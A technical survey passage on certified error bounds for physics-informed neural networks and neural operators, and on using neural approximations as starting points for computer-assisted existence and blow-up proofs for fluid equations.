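Eiras and colleagues expect looser bounds for equations with third or higher derivatives, because each further derivative adds another chain of products. They considered networks for fluid flow in more dimensions, but the earlier papers came with neither trained models nor training code.

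Different training can make a network easier to certify. In physics-informed adversarial training, an inner search moves each collocation point a short distance towards a larger residual before the optimiser updates the weights. A Burgers network trained this way had a certified bound of 0.024 after 125,000 splits, compared with 0.103 after two million splits for the ordinary network. The adversarially trained network's error in the initial condition was somewhat larger, but still tiny. Eiras and colleagues could not get the training to run stably for the Schrödinger equation.

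### Certified integrals

Many theorems that bound the solution error in terms of the residual use the integral of the squared residual, so that integral is often a better quantity to bound than the maximum residual. For example, if a residual equals 1 on a millionth of the domain and 0 elsewhere, its maximum is 1 but its root mean square is only 0.001, and such a narrow spike may have little effect on the solution.

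Multiplying a bound on the maximum residual by the size of the domain gives a bound on the integral. For the Burgers network, this is 0.103 × 2, or about 0.21. This bound can be far larger than the actual integral because the calculation uses the worst-case value at every point.

Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen compute such integrals directly in *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (2026). Their method, AdaQuad, splits the domain into boxes and uses interval arithmetic to bound the integrand from below and above on each one. It then multiplies both bounds by the box's volume and adds up the lower and upper results separately.

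For example, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) from the previous section has an integral of exactly 1 over [−1, 1]. With a single box, interval arithmetic bounds the output within [0, 2] and the integral within [0, 4]. The bounds on the integral tighten to [0, 2] with two boxes, [0.5, 1.5] with four and [0.75, 1.25] with eight, so their width halves each time the number of boxes doubles.

A verifier searching for a maximum can ignore every box where the bound is already low enough, but an integral depends on all the boxes. In each round, AdaQuad therefore marks the boxes with the largest gaps until they account for a set share of the total gap, then splits only those. If the share is at least one half and splitting a marked box always halves its gap, the total gap falls by at least a quarter per round, and less than 0.02% of it remains after 30 rounds. The number of boxes also grows each round,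 so the gap does not fall at a steady rate over running time.

The same procedure works for integrals of the network's derivatives up to second order, which Sobolev norms combine with the integral of the function itself. It also works for the squared residual of a linear second-order equation. AdaQuad gives both lower and upper limits, so it can prove that a network's average residual is large without depending on which points happen to be sampled.

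Gründler and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks by a fixed factor per round under a splitting rule that requires a limit on how fast the interval bounds can change. For derivatives and residuals, they used plain halving instead, because the available limits on this rate are so conservative that they would force far too many splits. The proof does not cover plain halving in general, but the computed bounds are valid with either rule.

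In their experiments the gap did shrink at a steady rate. They tested networks with one or two inputs and either three hidden layers of 32 units or a single layer of 200, including 100 random starts of each design in one dimension. One of the three-layer networks was a PINN trained on an equation over the unit square whose exact solution is tanh(x + y − 1). The gap for its squared residual fell geometrically, and most of the remaining uncertainty was in a small part of the square.

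Gründler and colleagues plot accuracy as a shrinking gap but give no run times, so their method's speed can't be compared directly with that of ∂-CROWN. High accuracy will probably take a lot of computation. To certify a root-mean-square residual of 0.001 on the unit square, AdaQuad must bring the upper bound on the integral of the squared residual down to one millionth. The error of interval bounds shrinks only in proportion to the width of the box, so with even splitting in two dimensions, each further decimal digit takes about 100 times as many boxes. Tighter local bounds would help. Gründler and colleagues mention Taylor models, which enclose a function between polynomials and have allowed rigorous integration in up to about eight variables, though not for neural networks.

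### Newer work on speed and dimension

Recent papers have extended the range of quantities that verifiers can bound, but they offer less evidence on speed. *Trustworthy AI in numerics* (2025) gives computable bounds over a box of inputs for derivatives of any order, including mixed derivatives with respect to several inputs. The published version of ∂-CROWN goes only as far as second derivatives with respect to a single input. George and colleagues compute interval bounds on PINN residuals inside the proof assistant Lean, but they cover second derivatives only for a small set of low-dimensional cases.

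*Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026) studies Fourier neural operators rather than PINNs. These networks take a whole function as input, such as an initial state, and return another function. Encouragingly, for one fixed input function, a single pass gives certified limits on both the maximum and the root-mean-square residual. The lower and upper limits are only about a thousandth apart. But the networks and equations differ from those of Eiras and colleagues, so the result does not show how much faster a Burgers certificate would now be. The certificate also covers every position in the domain but only one input function, whereas neural operators are meant to handle many.

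Another approach avoids differentiating the network. Anwer and colleagues work with PINNs whose output is a piecewise-linear function on a mesh, as in standard engineering software. The differential equation then becomes a finite system of numerical equations, whose residual is a finite list of numbers that a program can check one by one. They turn that list into error intervals for individual values of the solution. The intervals are fully computable for a class of one-dimensional reaction-diffusion equations. They also tested the intervals' calibration on a large three-dimensional elasticity benchmark.

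## From a small residual to a bounded solution error

The Burgers certificate in the previous section proves that the network's residual never exceeds about 0.32. An engineer would rather know how far the velocity itself can be wrong. A transfer rule connects the two:

solution error ≤ C × residual + boundary and initial terms

The residual here is a certified upper bound over the whole domain, and C is the stability constant. The other terms are the network's certified errors on the boundary and at the starting time, each multiplied by its own constant. These constants depend on the equation, the domain, the time span and how error is measured, but not on the network. Once someone has derived them for an equation, they apply to any sufficiently smooth approximate solution, whatever method produced it.

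Mukherjee and colleagues state the rule as a theorem and work out constants for six kinds of equation. Their theorem also covers sampled residuals, with an extra term for changes between the samples.

### How errors grow in time

The simplest case is an ordinary differential equation x′ = F(x), which gives the rate of change of a state x. Suppose F has Lipschitz constant L, meaning |F(a) − F(b)| ≤ L|a − b| for any two states a and b. The network's trajectory x̂ satisfies x̂′ = F(x̂) + r, where the residual r has size at most R.

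Let e be the distance between x̂ and the true trajectory. The two trajectories separate for two reasons: F differs between the two states by at most Le, and the residual adds at most R. So e grows at a rate of at most Le + R. A quantity that starts at e₀ and grows at exactly that rate reaches

e₀ e^(LT) + R(e^(LT) − 1)/L

at time T, and e cannot exceed it. Mukherjee and colleagues obtain the same formula from Gronwall's inequality, the standard theorem for arguments of this kind.

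With no initial error, a residual of 0.01 and a time span of 1, the limit is 0.017 for L = 1 and 22 for L = 10. An initial error grows by a factor of 2.7 in the first case and 22,000 in the second.

Some equations do amplify errors this much. For x′ = 10x and a constant residual of 0.01, the error at time 1 is about 22. But x′ = −10x has the same Lipschitz constant, and its error never exceeds 0.001 because nearby trajectories converge. The constant L measures how strongly F depends on the state, but not whether that dependence pulls trajectories together or apart, so a good bound for a stable system needs a measure that distinguishes the two.

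Mukherjee and colleagues likewise point out that their own formula is already practically useless when L = 5 and T = 2. To address this, they work through short time intervals. On each one, they compute a region that must contain the solution, then estimate a matrix of Lipschitz constants for that region alone, with one entry for each pair of state variables.

They applied this to the Van der Pol oscillator,

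x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = −x₁ + μ(1 − x₁²)x₂

which has no single Lipschitz constant for the whole plane because of the cubic term. The network had two layers of 10 units, and dReal certified its residual for times from 0 to 1. The reference error is the difference from a standard numerical solution:

| μ | Limit for x₁ | Limit for x₂ | Reference error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.00031 |
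| 2 | 0.016 | 0.030 | 0.00021 |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.069 | 0.00019 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.128 | 0.00070 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.232 | 0.00122 |

Larger values of μ make the equation stiffer, and the error bound for x₂ rises about fourteenfold from the first row to the last. The bound is 54 times the reference error for μ = 1 and between about 140 and 360 times for the other values. While x₁ is between −1 and 1, the term with μ adds energy to the oscillator, so errors in x₂ can grow at a rate of up to μ.

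One time unit is also short for this system. Mukherjee and colleagues also trained networks on the interval from 0 to 7, with μ = 1, and the results looked identical to the numerical solution on a plot. The mean squared residual was around one millionth, but one of the better networks had a residual of 0.018 at its worst sampled point. Even if L were only 1, the simple formula would give an error limit of 19 for that residual, while the solution itself stays within about 3 of zero.

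### A comparison function for Poisson's equation

The error bound does not always grow exponentially. Poisson's equation, u_xx + u_yy = f, describes steady states such as the temperature of a heated plate, and its stability constant on the unit square is only 1/8.

Suppose the network's residual never exceeds R inside the square and its boundary error never exceeds B. Let e be the network's output minus the true solution. Then e_xx + e_yy lies between −R and R, because the true solution has no residual.

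The proof compares e with a function that is easy to write down, w = x(1 − x)/2. This function is never negative on the square, and w_xx + w_yy = −1. Now consider

g = B + R·w − e

Here g_xx + g_yy = −R − (e_xx + e_yy), which is never positive. By the maximum principle, such a function has its lowest value on the boundary. (A plate with heat sources but no heat sinks is coldest somewhere on its edge.) On the boundary g is at least B − e, which is at least zero, so g is nonnegative everywhere and e ≤ B + R·w. The same argument with −e in place of e covers errors of the opposite sign. Since w is largest at x = 1/2, where it equals 1/8,

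|e| ≤ B + R/8

Mukherjee and colleagues use the factor r²/(2n) for a domain in n dimensions that fits inside a ball of radius r. The unit square fits in a circle with r² = 1/2, so its factor is again 1/8, and the unit cube has the same factor. The best possible factor for the square is about 0.074, so 1/8 is less than twice as large as necessary.

The rule also covers equations with an extra term cu on the left, provided that c is never positive. It can fail for positive c. For example, when c = 2π², any multiple of sin(πx)sin(πy) satisfies the equation with f = 0 and vanishes on the boundary. A network could then have zero residual and zero boundary error and still be arbitrarily far from the intended solution, so no stability constant exists.

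### Five certified solutions of PDEs

Mukherjee and colleagues applied rules like this to five PDEs. They divided two-dimensional domains into 100 × 100 equal boxes, then bounded each source of error with autoLiRPA, an implementation of the LiRPA method from the previous section. On an Nvidia H100 graphics processor, bounding the residual took 34 to 45 minutes for each of the Poisson, heat and wave equations.

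| Equation | Certified residual | Limit on solution error | Norm of the limit | Reference error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisson | 0.0321 | 0.00403 | maximum | 0.00180 |
| Heat | 0.00316 | 0.00345 | maximum | 0.00266 |
| Wave | 0.000072 | 0.000465 | L² | 0.000251 |
| Allen-Cahn | 0.0228 | 0.0409 | L² | 0.0219 |
| Linear elasticity | 0.00508 | 0.0155 | H¹ | 0.0106 |

The L² norm is the square root of the integral of the squared error over space. The H¹ norm also counts errors in the first derivatives.

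For Poisson's equation, the boundary error was at most 0.0000174, and 0.0000174 + 0.0321/8 reproduces the limit of 0.00403. The true solution peaks at about 0.05, so the certificate guarantees an error of at most about 8% of the peak.

The heat equation needs a different comparison function, B + Rt, where B is now the larger of the initial and boundary errors. The residual can add at most R to the error in each unit of time. With B = 0.00029 and R = 0.00316, the error over one unit of time is at most 0.00029 + 0.00316 = 0.00345.

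The wave equation has no maximum principle of this kind, so the proof bounds the energy of the error, which combines its size, slope and speed. The residual acts as a force on the error, and the square root of the energy grows at most in proportion to the accumulated residual, so the bound grows linearly with time if the residual stays constant. The bound also requires certified bounds on the initial slope of the error and on how fast the boundary error changes. One step of the printed proof omits a factor of √2, but the result still holds for the constants in this example because the fixed ends force the error to have some slope, which adds energy.

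In the Allen-Cahn equation, u_t + ρu(u² − 1) = νu_xx, the cubic part can only shrink the difference between two solutions, while the linear part can make it grow at rate ρ. The error bound therefore multiplies the residual by (e^(ρT) − 1)/ρ. This factor is 1.7 for the test's values, ρ = 1 and T = 1, and would be 29 for ρ = 5 with the same T.

### How much weight these results can bear

Four of the five networks are extreme learning machines (ELMs). An ELM has a single hidden layer, here with 1,600 units, whose weights are random and fixed. A least-squares fit sets the output weights in one step. Such networks are very accurate on small linear problems, but fitting them avoids most of the difficulty of training an ordinary PINN. The fifth network, for the Allen-Cahn example, is a deep PINN with eight hidden layers of 20 units. All five problems have two inputs.

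For the first three equations, the certified limit is at most about 2.2 times the reference error. This ratio doesn't show how close the limit is to the actual error, because the reference errors are also upper limits. Mukherjee and colleagues computed them by using autoLiRPA to bound the difference between the network and the known solution over the whole domain, which took between 16 and 27 minutes per equation. The actual errors may be much smaller. When they fitted ELMs of the same width to a heat equation in three space dimensions, the largest error at thousands of test points was below 0.00000005. If the one-dimensional network is similarly accurate, nearly all of its reference error of 0.00266 comes from loose bound propagation, and finer boxes should lower both the reference error and the certified limit.

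It is also unclear whether all the reference errors use the same norm as the limits. For the heat equation, the text describes the maximum difference, while the table's caption gives the L² norm. The tables don't give a norm for the other equations. The Allen-Cahn reference comes from a numerical solver, since that problem has no closed-form solution.

In the published table, the boundary and residual columns for Allen-Cahn and elasticity appear to be swapped. Switching them back, as in the table above, reproduces both limits on the solution error and also explains why the supposed boundary checks took much longer than the residual checks. The text describes the certified errors for Allen-Cahn as maxima. If so, converting them to the L² norm on an interval of length 2 adds a factor of √2, and the limit should be about 0.058 instead of 0.041.

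The error bound for the elasticity problem has a more serious flaw, because its proof replaces a norm that depends on how rapidly the boundary error varies along the edge with a multiple of the maximum error. This step fails in general, since a very small error can still oscillate rapidly enough to make the norm large. The boundary term accounts for 0.013 of the total of 0.0155, so the total is not a proven bound. The stated exact solution also violates the problem's condition that the displacement is zero on the boundary.

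### Earlier and alternative error bounds

In *Certified machine learning*, Hillebrecht and Unger (2022) derived an upper bound on a PINN's error for ordinary differential equations. The bound can be computed without knowing the true solution and applies to inputs outside the training data. According to *Neural functional a posteriori error estimates* (2024), the method uses the exponential formula derived above and a second neural network to interpolate the residual. The result is therefore a proven bound only if the interpolation error is also bounded.

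Later in 2022, Hillebrecht and Unger extended the approach to PDEs and applied it to the transport, heat, Navier-Stokes and Klein-Gordon equations. The extension uses semigroup theory, which describes how a system's state evolves over time. For a linear equation, a residual at time s acts like a small disturbance whose effect evolves until time T. If disturbances grow by a factor of at most Me^(ωt) over a time t, the error at time T is at most the initial error times Me^(ωT), plus the integral over s from 0 to T of the residual's size at time s times Me^(ω(T−s)). For the heat equation with fixed boundary values, ω is negative, so earlier errors decay.

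*Trustworthy AI in numerics* points out that this method's numerical integration depends on assumptions, and suggests that rigorous integration could remove them. AdaQuad, the integration method from the previous section, might do this.

Measuring the residual differently can also tighten the bound, because the maximum residual can greatly exaggerate an error that oscillates. Suppose the error in a one-dimensional Poisson problem is 0.001 sin(1000x), as in the earlier example. Its second derivative reaches 1,000, so the factor 1/8 gives an error limit of 125, which is 125,000 times too large.

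*A posteriori certification of PDE approximations with particular application to neural networks* (Ernst, Rekatsinas and Urban, 2025) uses a weaker norm in which such oscillations largely cancel. A fast classical solver computes this norm by solving an auxiliary problem. If the domain has a complicated shape, the computation uses simpler domains related to it. The method gives lower and upper bounds on the error in the equation's natural norm, for steady problems and for ones that evolve like the heat equation. In the oscillating example, the natural norm measures the error in slope, which is about 0.7, so even a sharp bound in that norm would not show that the solution's values are accurate to 0.001.

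### Accepting or rejecting a trained network

In practice, someone has a trained network and a tolerance, and wants to know whether the network is accurate enough. *Trustworthy AI in numerics* turns the transfer rule into a program for this decision and works it out for the heat equation. For one space dimension, x between −1 and 1, and diffusivity κ, the rule is

largest L² error at any time ≤ (√2/(π√κ)) × L² norm of the residual + L² norm of the initial error

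The program proceeds as follows:

1. It divides the domain into small boxes, computes the residual at the centre of each and adds up the squares, weighted by the size of the box.
2. It bounds how fast the residual can change within each box, which limits the error of that sum.
3. It does the same for the initial error and inserts the upper limits into the rule. If the result is below the tolerance, it accepts the network. If not, it halves the boxes and starts again.

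Any network the program accepts is accurate enough, but the program could run forever on an accurate network if its error resembles the one in the oscillating example. The paper therefore also proves an inequality in the other direction, which bounds the residual in terms of the errors in the network and its derivatives up to second order. A second program receives an endless sequence of networks and interleaves the checks, so that a check that never finishes doesn't block the others. If some of the networks approach the true solution, and their derivatives approach its derivatives, this program will eventually accept one.

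The published algorithm either accepts a network or keeps refining, although the abstract says the algorithms also detect and reject networks that miss the desired accuracy. A rejection step would be easy to add, since the sum in step 1 also gives a lower bound on the residual, and the program could stop once that bound rules out acceptance. But this would only show that the rule cannot certify the network, and the solution error might still be within the tolerance.

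The method assumes two hidden layers and an activation function of the form max(0, z)ⁿ with n at least 3, although according to the paper it should also extend to tanh. It also requires known limits on the slope of the initial state and exact zeros on the boundary. Multiplying the network's output by 1 − x² guarantees these zeros.

The printed example shows that the calculation is feasible but does not certify a useful solution. For a network with two layers of 100 units, the squared L² norm of the residual was 0.0000134, with an uncertainty of about 5%. The calculation took 10 hours on an Nvidia A10 graphics processor and used about three billion boxes. However, the squared norm of the initial error was 1.025, while that of the initial state, sin(πx), is exactly 1. The certified error bound is therefore about 1.02, slightly larger than the bound of 1 for a function that is zero everywhere.

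### Can anyone guarantee the training in advance?

*Trustworthy AI in numerics* argues that checking after training is the only general option, based on results about optimisation problems as basic as linear programming. When an algorithm can read its input only as approximations, though to any precision it requests, some families of problems have a threshold accuracy that algorithms can reach efficiently but that none can reliably improve on. No randomised algorithm can beat this threshold with a probability above one half. The paper concludes that the same obstacle affects the harder optimisation problems involved in training networks, so a theorem that an accurate network exists does not mean that training will find it.

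These results concern whole families of problems and do not show that training must fail for a particular PINN, or even that it fails often. But there is reason to check a network after training even without them. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that networks converge to the true solution if their training error tends to zero and they do not become arbitrarily steep. An optimiser is not guaranteed to meet these conditions on a given problem, whereas a certificate for the finished network doesn't depend on how the training went.

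### Equations without a useful constant

For the Burgers network, the error bound depends heavily on the choice of norm. The comparison argument for the heat equation also works for Burgers' equation, but the error can grow wherever the velocity decreases with position, at a rate equal to the steepness of the decrease. In the standard test problem, the velocity develops a sharp front with a slope of about −150. Over one unit of time, the simple form of this rule allows errors to grow by a factor of up to e^150, which is more than 10⁶⁵. Tracking how the slope changes over time would lower the exponent, but not nearly enough to make the bound useful.

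The average error can be bounded much more tightly. For Burgers' equation, the integral of the absolute error over space never grows faster than the integral of the absolute residual, however steep the front is. If the network met the initial and boundary conditions exactly, the certified residual of 0.32 would limit its average error at time 1 to 0.32. This limit is loose for a velocity that runs from −1 to 1, but it is still meaningful, and a tighter residual certificate would lower it in proportion.

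Nearby solutions of a chaotic system separate exponentially, so the error bound for a long forecast grows exponentially whatever norm is used. Suppose that errors grow tenfold in each unit of time. To guarantee an error below 0.01 after 10 units, the residual would have to stay below about 2 × 10⁻¹², and each further unit would require another factor of 10. A residual of 0.00007, the smallest in the table of PDE results, would guarantee that accuracy for about two and a half units. Restarting the bound on short intervals, as in the Van der Pol example, tightens the constants, but the bound must still include the growth that really occurs.

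For turbulent flow, the standard energy argument gives a bound too large to be useful. It lets errors grow exponentially at a rate set by the steepest velocity gradients, which belong to small eddies that turn over many times while the large ones turn once. Neither Mukherjee and colleagues nor *Trustworthy AI in numerics* gives a constant for such flows. The latter adds that some differential equations can simulate a general-purpose computer, so a bound may exist that no algorithm can compute.

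Engineers who simulate turbulence usually want averages, such as the mean drag on a wing, which can be predictable even when individual eddies are not. But the transfer rule bounds the distance to one particular solution, so certifying an average would require a different theorem.

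## Neural approximations as the starting point of mathematical proofs

The transfer rule bounds the distance between a network and the true solution, so it is useful only if a true solution exists. For some nonlinear equations, nobody knows whether one does. Even then, a computer can sometimes use an approximate solution to prove that an exact solution exists within a known distance of it.

### From an approximate root to an exact one

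The argument is the same for functions as for numbers, so we can illustrate it with the equation x² = 2. Suppose we know only that 1.414 is nearly a solution. Its residual is 1.414² − 2 = −0.000604. Newton's method divides this residual by the slope of x² at 1.414, which is 2.828, so one step moves the guess by about 0.0002136.

A single step proves nothing, so we study the function

T(x) = x − (x² − 2)/2.828

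which leaves x unchanged exactly when x² = 2. Consider the ball of all numbers within 0.00022 of 1.414. T moves the centre by 0.0002136. For any other x in the ball, T(x) differs from T(1.414) by (x − 1.414)²/2.828, which is less than 0.00000002. So T maps the whole ball into itself. It also contracts the ball, bringing any two points at least 6,000 times closer together.

If we apply T repeatedly, the resulting points stay in the ball and the steps between them shrink towards zero, so the points converge to one that T leaves unchanged. That point is a root. The ball can't contain a second root, because T would have to bring the two closer together while leaving both where they are.

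A small residual does not by itself prove that a solution exists. At x = 0, the equation x² + 0.000001 = 0 has a residual of one millionth, about 600 times smaller than in the example, but it has no real solution. The argument fails here because it divides by the slope, which is zero at x = 0.

### The same argument for functions

For a differential equation F(u) = 0, the unknown u is a function, and the slope is replaced by the linearised operator, which describes how F responds to a small change in u. Instead of dividing by the slope, one applies an operator A that approximately inverts the linearised operator at the approximate solution ū.

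The Newton-Kantorovich theorem then needs three constants. As *Recent advances about the rigorous integration of parabolic PDEs* (2025) sets them out, Y bounds the corrected residual A·F(ū), Z₁ bounds the error of A as an inverse, and Z₂ bounds how fast the linearised operator changes near ū, after multiplication by A. If some radius r satisfies

½Z₂r² − (1 − Z₁)r + Y < 0 and Z₁ + Z₂r < 1

then exactly one true solution lies within r of ū. For x² = 2, the constants are Y = 0.0002136, Z₁ = 0 and Z₂ = 0.707, and r = 0.00022 passes both tests. *Computer-assisted proofs of periodic solutions of state-dependent delay equations beyond perturbative regimes* (2026) uses nearly the same theorem for equations in which the rate of change depends on past states.

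Cadiot, Ionescu and colleagues (2026), in part II of *On the Non-Uniqueness of Solutions of the Axi-Symmetric Swirl-Free Navier-Stokes Equations*, give a version with concrete numbers. They prove that the Navier-Stokes equations, the standard model of viscous flow, can have two different solutions with the same initial velocity, if that velocity is rough enough. The proof needs an exact flow profile, and they started from an approximate one with these certified bounds:

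- The residual is at most 6 × 10⁻¹².
- The inverse of the linearised operator multiplies sizes by at most 164.
- The nonlinear term is at most 0.08 times the square of the correction.

One step of the iteration turns any correction in the ball of radius 10⁻⁹ into one of size at most 164 × (6 × 10⁻¹² + 0.08 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 9.84 × 10⁻¹⁰, which just fits inside the ball. The contraction is extremely strong because the nonlinear term is so small here.

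The inverse was hard to bound because the usual approach fails for this operator. That approach uses an energy inequality to show that the operator cannot shrink any function by more than a fixed factor. Cadiot and colleagues added 26 correction terms to the operator, which made the inequality hold with a constant of 1/10. They then showed that the original operator can reproduce the corrections with a combined error of at most 0.0005. Since this error is far below 1/10, the original operator also has an inverse.

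These constants determine how accurate an approximate solution has to be, so a residual that is small enough for one equation may be too large for another. If K bounds the inverse and N the nonlinear term, this kind of argument works whenever the residual is below 1/(4K²N). With K = 164 and N = 0.08, the limit is about 0.0001, and the residual in the existence step was far below that. If K were 100,000, the limit would be 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

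### Upper and lower solutions

*Learn and Verify* avoids the linearised operator by trapping the true solution between two functions, an upper solution and a lower solution. It treats a single ordinary differential equation u′ = f(t, u) with a given starting value. The upper solution starts at or above that value and satisfies ū′ ≥ f(t, ū) at all times, while the lower solution satisfies the reverse inequalities.

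If the true solution reached the upper solution from below, it would have slope f(t, ū) at that point, and the upper solution would have at least as large a slope, so the true solution can't cross it. To handle equal slopes, the proof raises the upper solution slightly and then lets this increase shrink to zero. The theorem also states that a solution exists between the lower and upper solutions if the lower solution stays below the upper solution and f is continuous between them.

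Three networks supply these functions. An ordinary PINN gives an approximate solution û, and two other networks, v and w, give the candidates û − v and û + w. The last layer of v and w keeps their values between 0 and a chosen tolerance ε, so the band is always narrower than 2ε. Training penalises candidates that violate the inequalities or only barely satisfy them, which leaves a margin for the proof.

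The verifier then divides the time span into 100 intervals and checks the inequalities on each with interval arithmetic, halving any interval where the check is inconclusive. Verification usually takes a few seconds, after up to 20 minutes of training. The Burgers certificate of Eiras and colleagues took hundreds of times longer to compute than the network took to train, but it had to bound second derivatives over two inputs. This verifier handles one input and a first derivative, and it only has to determine the sign of an expression, which the margin makes easier.

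The simplest test was the logistic equation for population growth, u′ = u(1 − u/2), starting from u = 0.5 and running for 10 units of time. Ordinary training often settled on a wrong solution until Tanaka and Yatabe, who developed the method, added a penalty on solutions near which small disturbances grow. With ε = 1/64, verification succeeded in at least 98% of runs after 300 epochs of training. With ε = 1/128, the rate fell to between 13% and 25%, depending on the number of layers, and with ε = 1/256 it was zero. The narrowest certified bands were thus less than 0.016 wide, for a solution that rises from 0.5 towards 2.

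In the second test, the growth rate oscillates and the maximum population slowly increases. With ε = 1/64, which gives a band less than 0.032 wide, four-layer networks succeeded in 99% of runs and six-layer networks in 41%. Without a known solution, a user could not have reliably told that the smaller network was the better choice.

The third equation, u′ = t² + u² with u(0) = 0, has a solution that becomes infinite shortly after t = 2. To keep the numbers moderate, the networks approximate (2 − t)·u instead of u. The proof has two parts:

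1. The verifier certifies a band up to t = 1.9375. The solution is therefore still finite at that time, and with the tightest tolerance it is at least 14.893.

2. From then on, u′ is at least u², so u grows at least as fast as the solution of v′ = v² that starts from 14.893. That solution becomes infinite after a further 1/14.893, or about 0.067.

Together these place the blow-up time between 1.9375 and 2.005. Most of the interval's width comes from the lower bound, which Tanaka and Yatabe chose in advance and could have raised.

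All three proofs cover the actual networks, not a simplified substitute. But the equations are easy by the standards of scientific computing. Rigorous solvers based on Taylor series already exist for ordinary differential equations, and *Learn and Verify* does not compare its method with them. The crossing argument also assumes a single unknown. In a system of equations, another component could push the solution across its bound, so the method would need extra conditions.

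### Searching for singularities in fluids

Blow-up is a much harder question for fluids. A fluid equation has a singularity if a smooth initial flow develops infinite gradients in finite time. Mathematicians have studied the question for the Navier-Stokes equations and the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity.

A computer can't follow a gradient to infinity, so researchers look for self-similar solutions, which keep their shape as they shrink and steepen. Burgers' equation without its viscosity term, u_t + u·u_x = 0, has one that is easy to write down:

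u(x, t) = √(1 − t) · U(y), where y = x/(1 − t)^(3/2)

The profile U solves U + U³ = −y. It is smooth and does not change with time, but the slope of u at x = 0 is −1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. One can therefore search for a singularity by searching for a fixed function, and a PINN can approximate that function and the exponents together.

Accuracy has been the main obstacle. According to Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *High precision PINNs in unbounded domains*, the profiles that PINNs find are often far too inaccurate for a rigorous proof. They reached a suitable precision for Burgers' equation. For the two-dimensional Boussinesq equations, which describe flow driven by differences in density, they used ten days of processor time to reduce the residual of an earlier PINN about a hundredfold, but still saw a need for further improvement.

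Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, went much further, partly by using a more precise optimiser and by training additional networks on the errors of earlier ones. They were looking for unstable singularities, in which the slightest change to the initial flow prevents the blow-up. Ordinary simulations struggle to find these because any numerical error pushes the flow off course. A PINN avoids this problem because it solves for the profile directly instead of stepping through time. The solutions cover three equations:

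| Equation | Solutions found | Largest residual on the test grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Córdoba-Córdoba-Fontelos, a one-dimensional model of fluid flow | stable and first unstable | about 10⁻¹³ |
| Same | second unstable | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Flow through a porous material | stable and three unstable | 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| Boussinesq with a boundary | stable and three unstable | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

The Boussinesq equations with a boundary closely resemble the Euler equations for axisymmetric flow enclosed by a solid wall. A fourth unstable Boussinesq solution is only a candidate because its accuracy is uncertain.

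None of these residuals is a proven bound, since each is a maximum over a dense grid of points. There is also evidence from stability, because the nth unstable solution should have n independent directions in which disturbances grow, and the computed solutions all do. But according to *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, computer-assisted proofs currently require a residual of about 10⁻¹³, and only the first row of the table reaches that level. For the first unstable solution in that row, the paper refers to a rigorous proof in a manuscript in preparation.

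### An Euler profile without walls

The boundary matters because it can help create and stabilise a singularity. Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar (2026), in *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³*, looked for a singularity in unbounded space with no external force, where earlier PINN searches had not succeeded. They let the singularity move along the axis of symmetry, treated its speed as another unknown, and used a PINN to find a profile with a mean squared residual of about 10⁻¹⁰.

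They converted the profile into a spline, a function made of polynomial pieces, and bounded its residual with Arb, a program for high-precision interval arithmetic. For the equation for the swirling motion, the bound was 0.0037 over the whole computational domain and 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ near the point where the singularity forms.

The next step is to show that an exact solution stays near the spline. The argument resembles the Newton one, but it follows a disturbance through time in rescaled coordinates. Let E measure the size of the disturbance. The conditional theorem of Ganeshram and colleagues starts from an inequality of the form

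rate of change of E² ≤ −aE² + bE³ + cE

where a measures how strongly the equation damps disturbances, b bounds the nonlinear terms and c comes from the residual. If some size δ satisfies bδ + c/δ < a, then E² must decrease whenever E reaches δ, so a disturbance that starts below δ stays below it. Such a δ exists exactly when a² > 4bc. Damping plays the role that the inverse bound played before, and a residual of 0.0037 may be small enough if the damping is strong.

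The missing piece is a proof that the actual constants satisfy this inequality:

| Claim | Standing |
| --- | --- |
| The spline nearly satisfies the profile equations | Proved, with interval arithmetic |
| Disturbances stay small if the constants satisfy the inequality | Conditional theorem, with detailed estimates in a companion paper |
| The leading terms damp disturbances | Reported as certified over most of the domain; partly numerical near two points where the flow almost stands still |
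| All the constants together satisfy the inequality | Open |
| An exact solution exists for all rescaled time | Open |
| The Euler equations blow up in this way | Numerical evidence only |

Ganeshram and colleagues call the remaining work within their framework primarily computational. That may be optimistic, since the calculation could show that the damping is too weak, and they accept that some estimates may need sharpening. In support of the profile, they point out that when the optimiser could vary the scaling exponent, the exponent settled near 0.5, the value that earlier theory had singled out. The profile also decays too slowly at large distances for known theorems to rule it out. Both checks make the profile more believable, but neither proves that an exact solution exists.

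The blow-up proof in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) rests on mathematical analysis, not on a neural approximation of a flow. An AI system produced the proof, and OpenAI released it with files for the Lean proof checker. Two weeks after the 8 September announcement, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof to be technically correct but very hard to learn from. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, had not accepted the proof when IBTimes Australia published *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. The result concerns a fluid driven by a smooth external force, which the prize rules allow. The question remains open for a fluid without such a force, according to Cadiot and colleagues.

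### Why the proof uses a spline instead of the network

Most of this work on fluids uses the network only to find the candidate. Ganeshram and colleagues explain that certifying the network would require bounding its output, its automatically computed derivatives and the maximum residual over the whole domain. For a deep network, this is the same slow calculation used for the Burgers certificate. A polynomial is easier to certify because its derivatives are also polynomials, which a program can compute exactly.

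Polynomials also make it easier to keep the cancellation between the terms of a residual. Cadiot and colleagues refined their profile with a classical method, then combined all the terms into one expression on each piece of their spline before bounding it. Polynomials can also help with the inverse bound. In *Constructive existence proofs and stability of stationary solutions to parabolic PDEs* (2026), the approximate solution is a finite list of polynomial coefficients, so a computer can treat the main part of the linearised operator as a matrix, while a separate estimate covers the infinitely many remaining coefficients.

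Replacing the network with a spline loses little accuracy. For the swirl equation, Ganeshram and colleagues found a maximum residual of 0.0036 for the network at 100 million random points, compared with an upper limit of 0.0037 for the spline. The replacement also does not affect the proof's validity, because an existence proof needs only a good approximation, however it was found.

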